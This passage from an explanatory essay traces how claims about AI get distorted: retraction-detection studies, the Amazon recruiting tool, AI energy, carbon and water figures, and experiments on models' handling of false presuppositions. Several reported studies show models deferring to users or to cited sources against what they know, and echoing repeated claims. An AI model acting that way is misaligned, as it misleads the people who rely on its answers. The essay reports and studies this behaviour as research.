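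The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. Together, the three models produced 55 false claims of retraction when he supplied the full text and 28 when he supplied only the title and abstract, each out of about 49,000 usable answers. With the full texts, the models gave no answer or ignored the required format almost as often as they gave a usable answer.

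All three models recognized the same 14 retracted articles, whereas chance would predict about one at most, so their correct answers were not just lucky guesses. But their explanations were often wrong. For example, Gemma listed "data fabrication" among the reasons a journal withdrew a paper on superconductivity, but the passages Thelwall quotes from the official notice do not mention it.

When a model answered that an article had not been retracted, its stated reason was often that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction. It had apparently searched the abstract for a notice instead of using what it had learned in training. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it instructed the model to answer "from its title and abstract". Thelwall acknowledges that a different prompt might produce better results.

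### Why criticism is harder to learn than a retraction

A paper is either retracted or not, and the journal announces a retraction in a notice, often adding "RETRACTED" to the article's title. A criticism usually appears in a separate paper and leaves the original unmarked. It may also be only partly right, or apply to only one of several findings. A model that learned about Nissim's paper would still have to distinguish the analogies, which the paper undermines, from the occupation scores, which it does not.

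Later papers also seldom mention criticism. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied more than 3,000 letters in leading journals criticising particular papers. In most of the journals, the criticised papers then gained citations as fast as similar papers that had received no letter. In the first few years, only about 10% of later papers that cited a criticised paper in the general science journals also cited the letter, compared with 15% in the physics journals, and the share then fell. The papers that cited the letter tended to be on subjects close to that of the criticised paper.

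These letters appeared in prominent journals and named the papers they criticized, so less conspicuous criticism may have even less effect. Citation counts cannot show how many authors read a letter and rejected it, though Chen and colleagues think it more likely that most never saw it. Either way, much of a model's training text will contain the claim without the reply, and how often a claim appears affects what the model learns.

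### Models that search

A model connected to the web can look up a retraction notice or a critical paper, so Thelwall's figures do not apply to it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) investigates removing outdated claims from the model itself, which some developers might prefer, but a web search can also find criticism published after training.

Searching does not guarantee a correct answer. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free online tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). The questions ranged from requests for an overview of the subject to whether the article was retracted and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles. Three tools marketed for scientific research did so for none. Newer and paid versions may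 do better.

Labenbacher and colleagues counted "heavily criticized" as a wrong answer because it omits that the journal withdrew the article. For the word analogy, the same phrase would be true but incomplete. A later paper can weaken an earlier one without a retraction, so a tool that checked a retraction database would find no problem with the 2016 paper.

A search for "homemaker" and "computer programmer" could also miss the criticism if it returned only papers that repeat the analogy. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) illustrates this kind of problem with ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. A large 2016 study failed to reproduce the effect, but a search of earlier papers would find experiments and reviews that all seem to support it. The paper argues this point but does not test it.

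### Models cite less critically

Even a model with information about a disagreement may leave it out of its writing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared how people and models cite earlier work. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed the sentences containing citations, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, the paper's title and section heading, and the number of works cited. They then asked each model to suggest real papers and write a replacement sentence.

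Another model then labelled each original and replacement sentence "supporting" if the cited work agreed with the paper, "contrasting" if it disagreed or was a rival or weaker method, and "mentioning" if it was only background. In the human sentences, 19% of citations were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% in the models' sentences, depending on the model.

One gap followed a sentence about giving AI systems a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. The human author had written that language models fail to use this ability when making decisions. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show such abilities.

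The models wrote a supporting sentence where the human one was contrasting in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, but wrote a contrasting sentence where the human one was supporting in only 3.6% to 7.6%. People had written about equal numbers of each, so random errors should have gone both ways about equally often.

The labelling model probably did not cause the gap. Three people labelled a sample of the original sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements, and by majority vote the contrasting share was 26% for the originals and 18% for the replacements. The task may explain part of the gap, because the surrounding sentences don't always show that the author meant to object. But giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract hardly changed its share of contrasting citations.

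Web search did not help either. In a sample chosen so that a third of the human citations were contrasting, 10.9% of GPT-5.1's citations were contrasting when it worked from memory and 10.2% when it used live search. The study covered only one field, the models it tested have since been replaced, and many of the citations it counted as contrasting only compare methods. Still, if current models have the same tendency, a model that finds both Bolukbasi's paper and Nissim's may cite Bolukbasi's as support and never mention Nissim's.

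## Amazon's recruiting tool: a single news report and the questions that assume too much

Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one news report. Critics of the "homemaker" analogy could run the puzzle again on the same word embedding, but nobody outside Amazon can rerun the recruiting tool. In the popular version of the case, Amazon built an AI to choose whom to hire, the AI rejected women, and Amazon scrapped it for that reason.

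### What Reuters reported

On October 10, 2018, Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Five anonymous sources familiar with the project told the reporter, Jeffrey Dastin, that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to review résumés and pick out the best candidates. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, did the work. The tool gave candidates one to five stars.

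According to these people, the team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015, Amazon had realized that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. One person said it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

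Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

### Three claims that the popular version merges

The popular version combines three claims: that the model was biased, that Amazon used it to hire, and that Amazon dropped it because of the bias. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

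The evidence of bias is fairly good. People who knew the project described specific words that lowered a candidate's score, and a model trained mostly on men's résumés could easily learn such a pattern. Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems, and Dastin reports no denial of the bias. But the report contains no measurements, such as how many of the 500 models marked down résumés containing "women's", or by how many stars.

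Whether Amazon used the tool to hire is disputed. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but Dastin notes that it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if looking at a ranking does not count as evaluating anyone. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), in the trade publication Recruiter, adds that the project never went beyond a trial, but names no source. A biased ranking can keep someone from getting an interview even if the recruiter also considers other things, so some women may have lost out, though the Reuters report does not identify any.

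Some copies of the report lack Amazon's denial. In BusinessLIVE's *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that turned into a misogynist* (2018), apparently an earlier version, Amazon declines to comment on the tool. A person or model that found only this copy would not know that anyone disputed the tool's use.

The claim that Amazon dropped the tool because of bias is the weakest. The sources said that executives had lost hope for the project, that poor data led the tool to recommend unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and that Amazon shut it down when its results were almost random. Bias may have contributed, but the team kept working on the tool for a year or more after Amazon noticed the bias.

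The Reuters headline mentions the bias but doesn't give it as the reason Amazon scrapped the tool. A *Fortune* article published the same day, *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018), does give it as the reason, using the word "because" in its headline. Two days later, Rachel Goodman, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer whom Dastin had quoted, wrote in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018) that Amazon canned the project "just a year later", when the discrimination became clear. Her account omits the time between the discovery of the bias and the project's closure.

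Later accounts described lower scores as rejections. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* (2022), the White House wrote that a hiring tool "rejected women applicants for spurious and discriminatory reasons", citing only the Reuters report. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) repeated the claim. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon used the tool from 2014 to early 2017 to select qualified candidates. *Designing for Ethical AI* says the tool filtered out graduates of women's colleges. None of these four accounts adds evidence beyond the Reuters report.

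Scholars can use the case without settling whether Amazon ever used the tool. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) ask in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* how European law would treat such a tool. They report Amazon's statement that it never used the algorithm, then assume "for the sake of our argument" that a company had deployed it in the EU, which does not weaken their legal analysis.

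### What no outsider has been able to check

Outsiders have not been able to examine the models, the training data, the rankings or the records of whom Amazon went on to hire. They cannot even tell what the models learned to predict. Dastin wrote only that the models picked up patterns in résumés that people had submitted to Amazon. Later writers described the data more specifically, but in different ways. Goodman describes it as the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, and *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) similarly refers to "its own workforce". Privacy International describes it as Amazon's past hiring decisions.

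The lesson to draw from the case depends on which data the model learned from. A model that learned from hiring decisions could have copied the prejudice of past recruiters. If it learned only from who had applied, it could have picked up the shortage of women in the field even if no recruiter had been unfair. Weerts and colleagues draw a similar distinction between data that measures people's abilities badly and data that accurately reflects an unequal world. Only Amazon has the records that could show which explanation is correct.

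"Reject" may also be the wrong word. Dastin describes the tool as reviewing applicants' résumés, but also says the team's goal was to search the web for people worth recruiting. If the tool found someone online and ranked them low, there would have been no application to reject.

### Questions that take the story for granted

A user who has heard the popular version may ask a chatbot, "How many women did Amazon's AI reject?" The question contains a presupposition, a claim that the speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example "How old is the king of France?" Anyone who answers "65" has accepted that France has a king. Linguists call this accommodation, and it is usually harmless. For example, when a colleague mentions that her sister is visiting, people accept that she has a sister without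 asking for proof.

The Amazon question presupposes that the tool could turn people down and that it turned down some women. A model could accurately reply that Reuters did not give a number, but the user would still believe that the tool rejected women and that only the total was missing. Other wordings presuppose other parts of the popular version. For example, "When did Amazon stop using its sexist hiring AI?" presupposes that Amazon used the tool.

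### Tests with false presuppositions

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether models correct a false presupposition when they know the facts. They took the positions of four German parties on 38 issues from an official voting guide and wrote 882 questions that presupposed the opposite of a party's position. One asked whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, which it did not. Each of three models answered every question three times, and human annotators labelled the answers:

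| | Rejected the presupposition | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. The researchers also asked about each position directly, six times. When GPT-4o got all six direct answers right, it still rejected the matching false presupposition all three times in only 53% of cases. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o's direct answers fit this idea, since it was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no.

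These models date from 2024 and do not write out their reasoning before they answer, which many newer ones do. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether reasoning helps. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into requests with five strengths of presupposition. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the weakest version asked the model to verify the claim and the strongest demanded a report confirming it. GPT-OSS 20B, which was also one of the tested models, judged whether each answer agreed with the claim. The share of answers that disagreed with false claims fell as the wording grew stronger, here for two models with reasoning turned on:

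| Wording of the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84% | 79% |
| Tentative belief | 79% | 69% |
| Firm belief, asking for evidence | 76% | 63% |
| Request for a supporting article | 70% | 50% |
| Demand for a confirming report | 59% | 30% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models still left 26% to 42% of false presuppositions unchallenged. The last two rows probably exaggerate the problem, because a person may want a one-sided article for a debate, and a model that writes one has not necessarily missed the false presupposition. But accuracy also fell from the first row to the third, where the user only asked for information.

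Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 answers that supported false claims. In 57% of cases, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning, yet many of the answers that followed stated the false claim confidently. Such answers lack faithful uncertainty because they omit the doubt expressed in the reasoning.

### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

A model that searches the web for the Amazon case may find the question's assumption confirmed on a government page. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether deferring to a source is the same weakness as deferring to a user. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. The note attributed the answer either to "the verified source" or to the user, who claimed to be an expert and to be pretty sure of it.

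The source note made seven of the eight models abandon between 45% and 88% of the answers they had originally got right. Most of them gave way more often to the source than to the user. The exception, Gemini-3.1-Pro, did not give way more often under either note. The researchers varied the wording on five models, and hedged notes had the least effect on all five.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the two tendencies inside the models. A model's activity at any point is a vector, as a word is in an embedding. For each kind of note, they averaged the vectors with the note and subtracted the average without it, which gave a direction. To remove a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, from an activity vector *h*, they calculated:

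*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

This subtracts the part of *h* that points along *v* and leaves the rest alone, much as the 2016 debiasing method did with gender in word embeddings. If both notes worked through the same mechanism, removing either direction should have reduced both kinds of agreement about equally. In percentage points, agreement with wrong answers changed as follows:

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
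|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

The source and user directions are clearly separate in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. They overlap in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, the researchers could not separate the effect of the source from that of the model's general role as an assistant.

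Training a model to resist pressure from users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to sources. Such a model might reject a user's insistence that Amazon's AI rejected women, then accept the same claim from a White House page. The experiment used trivia and labelled the source as verified, so it cannot show how often this would happen with ordinary web pages. Ignoring sources would not help either, because the Reuters report is the best evidence available. The model has to detect that the White House page cites that report but makes a stronger claim.

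### What correcting users costs

A developer could instruct a model to check every presupposition before it answers. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several such methods on four sets of questions. In a typical method, the model lists a question's presuppositions, checks each and then writes its answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored every model's answers, including its own, from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the answer clearly corrected a false presupposition or, for an ordinary question, made no needless correction.

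In almost every setting, methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions. To find out what this would mean in practice, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They weighted the two scores accordingly:

Overall score = 0.13 × (score on false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

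With these weights, a method has to gain about 6.7 points (0.87/0.13) on false presuppositions for every point it loses on ordinary questions. None of the checking methods did this, and simply asking the model the question scored best.

The checking was mainly at fault. Given presuppositions about cancer and no documents, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. With web search, it did much better on simple facts about people and places, rejecting 94% of the false presuppositions and accepting 76% of the true ones. That is still not accurate enough when most presuppositions are true. If 1,000 questions each contained one presupposition and 130 of these were false, the checker would correctly object to about 122 of the false ones and wrongly object to about 206 of the 870 true ones. Only 37% of its objections would be justified. As with the COMPAS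 labels, the reliability of a warning depends on the base rate as well as on the checker.

These results do not show that models should stop correcting people. The overall score penalizes needless and missed corrections equally, which is hard to accept for questions about cancer treatment. The 13% also comes from a small sample of general questions. False or doubtful presuppositions may be more common in questions about famous cases, because many people know only the popular version.

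### When the presupposition is uncertain

The tests by Lachenmaier and Wang divide presuppositions into true ones, which a model should accept, and false ones, which it should correct. "Amazon's AI rejected women" is disputed, so it fits neither group. A model that accepts it repeats the popular version, while one that replies that the tool never rejected anybody presents Amazon's side as established fact. A checker that rejects whatever it cannot verify would tend towards the second mistake, and so might a model rewarded for correcting users.

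The closest evidence comes from claims that Sathyanathan and colleagues labelled "mixed", meaning neither simply true nor simply false. An answer counted as correct if it neither agreed nor disagreed with the claim, or did both. With reasoning turned on, the models got only 4% to 18% of these right. Reasoning made some models much worse, with GPT-OSS 20B falling from 26% to 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 19% to 5%, because more of their answers only agreed or only disagreed. The labels are crude, and a careful answer that leaned slightly one way may have counted as wrong. A claim can also be mixed because known evidence points both ways, whereas the evidence about Amazon's hiring is missing.

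The model should state confidently that Reuters published no figure for how many women the tool rejected, that Amazon denied using it to evaluate candidates, and that outsiders have had no way to check. Answering "I'm not sure how many women it rejected" would not solve the problem, because it suggests that somebody else has the figure.

It also has to take the question apart. Amazon did build the tool, and the tool probably did mark down some women's résumés. Recruiters' use of it is disputed, and its effect on any woman's chances is unknown. A single verdict on the presupposition would get at least one of these wrong. An answer to "How many women did Amazon's AI reject?" could be:

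In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing five unnamed people, that an experimental Amazon tool for rating job candidates marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The five said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they saw the recommendations. The five sources also said that the tool's results were almost random, and that Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017 after executives lost hope in the project. No outsider has been able to check the tool or whether it affected anyone's chances of a job. Nobody has established that it rejected anyone, and there is no published figure for how many people it might have rejected.

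## Energy, carbon and water figures: numbers that lost their scope

Anyone can trace the best-known figures for AI's energy, carbon and water use to a published source, but few of the people who repeat them seem to do so. The popular versions are that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars, that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search, and that one data centre in Chile could use a thousand times as much water as the town around it.

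### Five cars

The five-car figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which gives estimates for two cases. Training one large Transformer, the design on which today's language models build, emitted about 192 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. A neural architecture search emitted 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. An average car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel, so the search emitted about as much as five cars and the single training run about 1/650 as much as one.

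Strubell and colleagues calculated both figures in the same way:

electricity in kWh = 1.58 × hours × power in watts / 1,000

emissions in pounds = 0.954 × electricity in kWh

The factor 1.58 accounts for the average data centre's overhead, mainly cooling, and 0.954 is the average emissions from American electricity in pounds per kilowatt-hour. Both estimates are based on an assumed power draw of 1,515 watts for a machine with eight graphics processors. The training run took 84 hours on this machine, and the search would have taken an estimated 274,120 hours.

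Within a week of the paper's release, Boing Boing (2019) linked to an *MIT Technology Review* article by the journalist Karen Hao, whose headline applied the five-car figure to "a single AI model". An AI researcher writing in The Conversation in late 2020 attributed the figure to "some estimates" of "training an AI model". Readers could not tell from that sentence that the figure described a rare procedure.

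The estimate for the search was also too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated it with the help of the Google engineers who had run the search:

| | Tonnes | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 estimate | 284 | 5.0 |
| Corrected for the size of the task | 15.2 | 0.27 |
| Also adjusted for Google's chips and data centre | 3.2 | 0.06 |

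The first correction fixes a misunderstanding. The engineers had saved time by searching with a smaller Transformer and processing an eighth as much text in each step, while Strubell and colleagues assumed the search used a full-size task. The second accounts for different equipment rather than an error, since the 2019 paper estimated what the search would emit on ordinary hardware in an average American data centre, and Google's equipment was nearly five times better.

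Google had an interest in a lower figure, but the calculation is detailed, and Patterson and colleagues accept some of the blame because the engineers had scattered the necessary details over several subsections of their paper. Patterson and colleagues add that developers can reuse the result of a search. Meena, a later chatbot, used the design this search found, which saved an estimated 48.5 tonnes in training, about 15 times what the search emitted.

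Training a large AI model can still emit a lot, though someone who knew only this correction might conclude otherwise. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3, from 2020, at 552 tonnes, or about ten cars. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, according to Luccioni and colleagues, which is 40 times the famous estimate, or about 200 cars. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, which Quartz has already converted into roughly 1,000 cars. The research group Epoch AI puts the same model at 154,000 tonnes, by multiplying an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity by the emissions rate of natural gas.

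At the other extreme, Luccioni and colleagues list a small language model whose training emitted 0.3 tonnes. No single number of cars describes the emissions from training "an AI model", so a chatbot that replaced five cars with the newer figure of 1,000 would repeat the original mistake.

### Ten Google searches

Luccioni and colleagues also traced the claim about ChatGPT and Google. In 2009, Google wrote in a blog post that an average search used 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours (Wh). In 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. That October, the researcher Alex de Vries published an estimate of about 3 Wh per exchange, ten times Google's 2009 figure for a search.

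If the 3 Wh figure came from Hennessy's remark, it is not evidence for the tenfold claim, because dividing 3 by 0.3 just gives back the ratio he stated. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and search engines worked differently in 2009. However, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes de Vries's figure as a calculation from hardware specifications and assumptions about typical prompts. The figure may have had some independent support, although the 0.3 Wh for a search would still date from 2009.

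Later estimates are about ten times lower. In February 2025, Epoch AI calculated roughly 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It attributed the difference to better models and hardware and to an earlier overestimate of how long answers are. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average query used about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025), but he gave no method. In August, Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh, as measured in its own data centres.

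*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. Five of them describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large chat service, and they fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only Google's is a measurement, but the agreement is fairly reassuring because the estimates come from different groups. Bahi settles on 0.34 Wh for a short answer. That is close to Google's figure for a search, but that figure is 17 years old, so it is a poor guide to the energy a search uses today.

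The 3 Wh estimate may not have been too high for its time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, so it must have been about 8 Wh in May 2024. Because energy use per prompt can change this quickly, an estimate needs a date as well as a source.

Writers who correct the number can make new mistakes. ITPro cited Altman against the tenfold claim but gave his figure as 0.034 Wh, ten times too low. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie did better in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025), where she set out Google's new measurement and acknowledged that the 3 Wh in her earlier article was possibly ten times too high.

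The old 3 Wh figure was still widespread in the news in April 2025. Of the 100 articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption that Luccioni and colleagues examined, 53% gave that figure or the tenfold comparison. Another 22% gave a different precise figure, which Luccioni and colleagues think probably came from the same 3 Wh. None of these articles, 75% of the sample, mentioned uncertainty or cited a source. The five-cars comparison appeared in 9%, although the search was for articles about using ChatGPT and the comparison is about training. The sample came from one Google News search, and some of the articles may predate Epoch AI's lower estimate.

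### What a query includes

People could also quote the newer figure of 0.3 Wh without its scope, including which equipment the researchers counted. In Google's measurement, the specialized chips that run the model used 58% of the energy. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 10%, and other server parts and the data centre's overhead used the rest. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the active chips, as many studies do, they got 0.10 Wh. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) likewise found that measuring only the graphics processors left out 41% to 45% of a system's energy.

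Google's 0.24 Wh also excludes training, the user's device and the networks outside the company's control.

The task matters far more than the equipment. Bahi gives these central estimates:

| Task | Energy | Compared with a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 times |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 440 times |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | about 6,300 times |

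An agent calls a model many times, and the model rereads a growing record of the work each time. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that agentic use has raised the median prompt length from about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68,000. Reasoning also adds tokens. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 in 44 paired tests of open-weight models.

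The figures for agents are the weakest in the table. They come from two people's records of their own use and range from 60 to 290 Wh for a single task. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) calls the energy consumption of agents "largely unexplored".

A median can also hide heavy use. Suppose 99 requests use 0.24 Wh each and one agent task uses 150 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.74 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of requests would miss most of the energy. Bahi calculates that a billion short answers a day would draw about 14 megawatts on average. If a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the draw would be about 63 gigawatts, close to what the consultancy Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026. He offers this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

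### A town's water

In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. Google's filing gave 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. A Chilean government document put the residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946 litres, and dividing Google's annual figure by this gives 1,045.

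Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, noticed that the second number was impossible. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he divided it by the population and the days in a year and got less than 0.2 litres per resident per day, at most a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. He suspected that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each.

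Hao (2025), working with a Chilean collaborator, confirmed in December that the government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. The residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, about 159 litres each a day, so the data centre's potential use was 1.045 times theirs. In the corrected sentence, the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos. Hao took responsibility for not checking whether the document's numbers made sense.

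Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres a second, which is the most that Google could have drawn. Masley argues that data centres normally use much less water than their permits allow. Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar limit and used about 20% of it. On that basis, he estimates that the Chilean data centre would have added 3% to demand on a water system serving about 650,000 people. (He made an error converting litres a day to litres a year, and the correct figure is about 2.6%.) Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on how much to discount the permitted maximum, so any choice would be speculation, and that companies can ask for higher limits later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the limit at three existing data centres by 48%.

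Hao's wording, "could use", is accurate for a maximum, but a reader may mistake it for a forecast. Masley's percentage depends on one American site and on comparing the data centre with a much larger population. As with COMPAS, a good answer would include the denominator each side used.

Hao also corrected a projection that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited, by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, gave that range for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, including water that is later returned. Power plants return most of what they take. The study's figure for consumption, the water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and added that the total includes water for generating electricity.

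Water figures for a single prompt differ for similar reasons. Elsworth and colleagues give 0.26 millilitres for the median Gemini prompt, counting only water that evaporates in cooling the data centres. The Riverside researchers, who also count water used to generate electricity, estimated 10 to 50 millilitres for a response from the older GPT-3. In WIRED, the computing researcher Jonathan Koomey argues against counting power plants' water, because people seldom count it for other industries.

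The local problem is still real, and a national or global average can't show whether a particular town has enough water. In the same WIRED article, Molly Taft points out that a request for more water than all the residents use is still large, and that Chile is nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought. Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Taft that water for data centres is not a near-term national crisis in the United States but will be a big problem in places already short of water.

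### When a search returns many copies

A model that searches the web for ChatGPT's energy use may find dozens of pages with the 3 Wh figure and a few with a newer one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested a simplified version of this choice. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, places and sources were fictional, so the models could not rely on what they learned in training.

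For each pair, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose an answer when the tables had no sources, then when they did:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the probability of answer A from 50% to 65%, for example, the model prefers A's source by 15 points.

Across the 13 models, the overall order was government, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. These are sensible rules of thumb, but repetition overturned them. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a social media claim presented in three ways:

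| Social media claim | Average change in preference | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points | Government |

A second copy from the same user had nearly as much effect as a copy from somebody else, even though it adds no evidence. Two users who shared one table had little effect, although they were a real majority. The models apparently responded to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

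Instructing the models to weigh credibility and ignore mere repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as it had originally given when the table appeared once. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources.

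The models also rarely declined to choose an answer, although nothing in the tables showed which was right. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without named sources.

The experiment used identical tables and multiple-choice answers, and the models did not reason before they answered. Real articles word the same claim in different ways, and a current model might detect that they share a source. Nobody seems to have tested models on the 3 Wh figure itself. But if the results carry over, both tendencies would make models favour the older number, because it appears often and in newspapers. It may also have appeared many times in a model's pretraining data.

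Copies deserve much less weight than independent findings. If a report of 3 Wh is twice as likely to appear when the figure is right as when it is wrong, ten reports based on independent measurements would multiply the odds that it is right by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them were copied from the tenth, the odds would only double. The model shouldn't ignore agreement either, since the agreement among the five estimates in Bahi's database is a good reason to believe them. It has to find out where each page got its number.

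Trusting official sources isn't enough either. In the Cerrillos case, a government document contained the wrong unit, and most models in the experiment preferred that kind of source. Dividing by the population exposed the error, and a language model can do that calculation quickly if something prompts it to.

Asked how much energy a ChatGPT query uses, a model that had traced the figures could write:

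A short text answer uses roughly 0.3 watt-hours of electricity. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining the calculation, and Google measured 0.24 for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. The common claim of 3 watt-hours, or ten times a Google search, dates from 2023 and relies on a 2009 figure for searches. Longer tasks use much more. One estimate is about 5 watt-hours for an answer with extended reasoning and 150 for a coding agent's task, but the evidence on agents is thin. Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train the model, and OpenAI's chief executive did not say whether his includes it.

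## The tank detector that learned the weather: a story that probably never happened

Lecturers and textbook writers have used the story of the tank detector for more than thirty years to warn students about neural networks. Nobody has traced it to a published source, whereas the best-known energy and water figures all have one.

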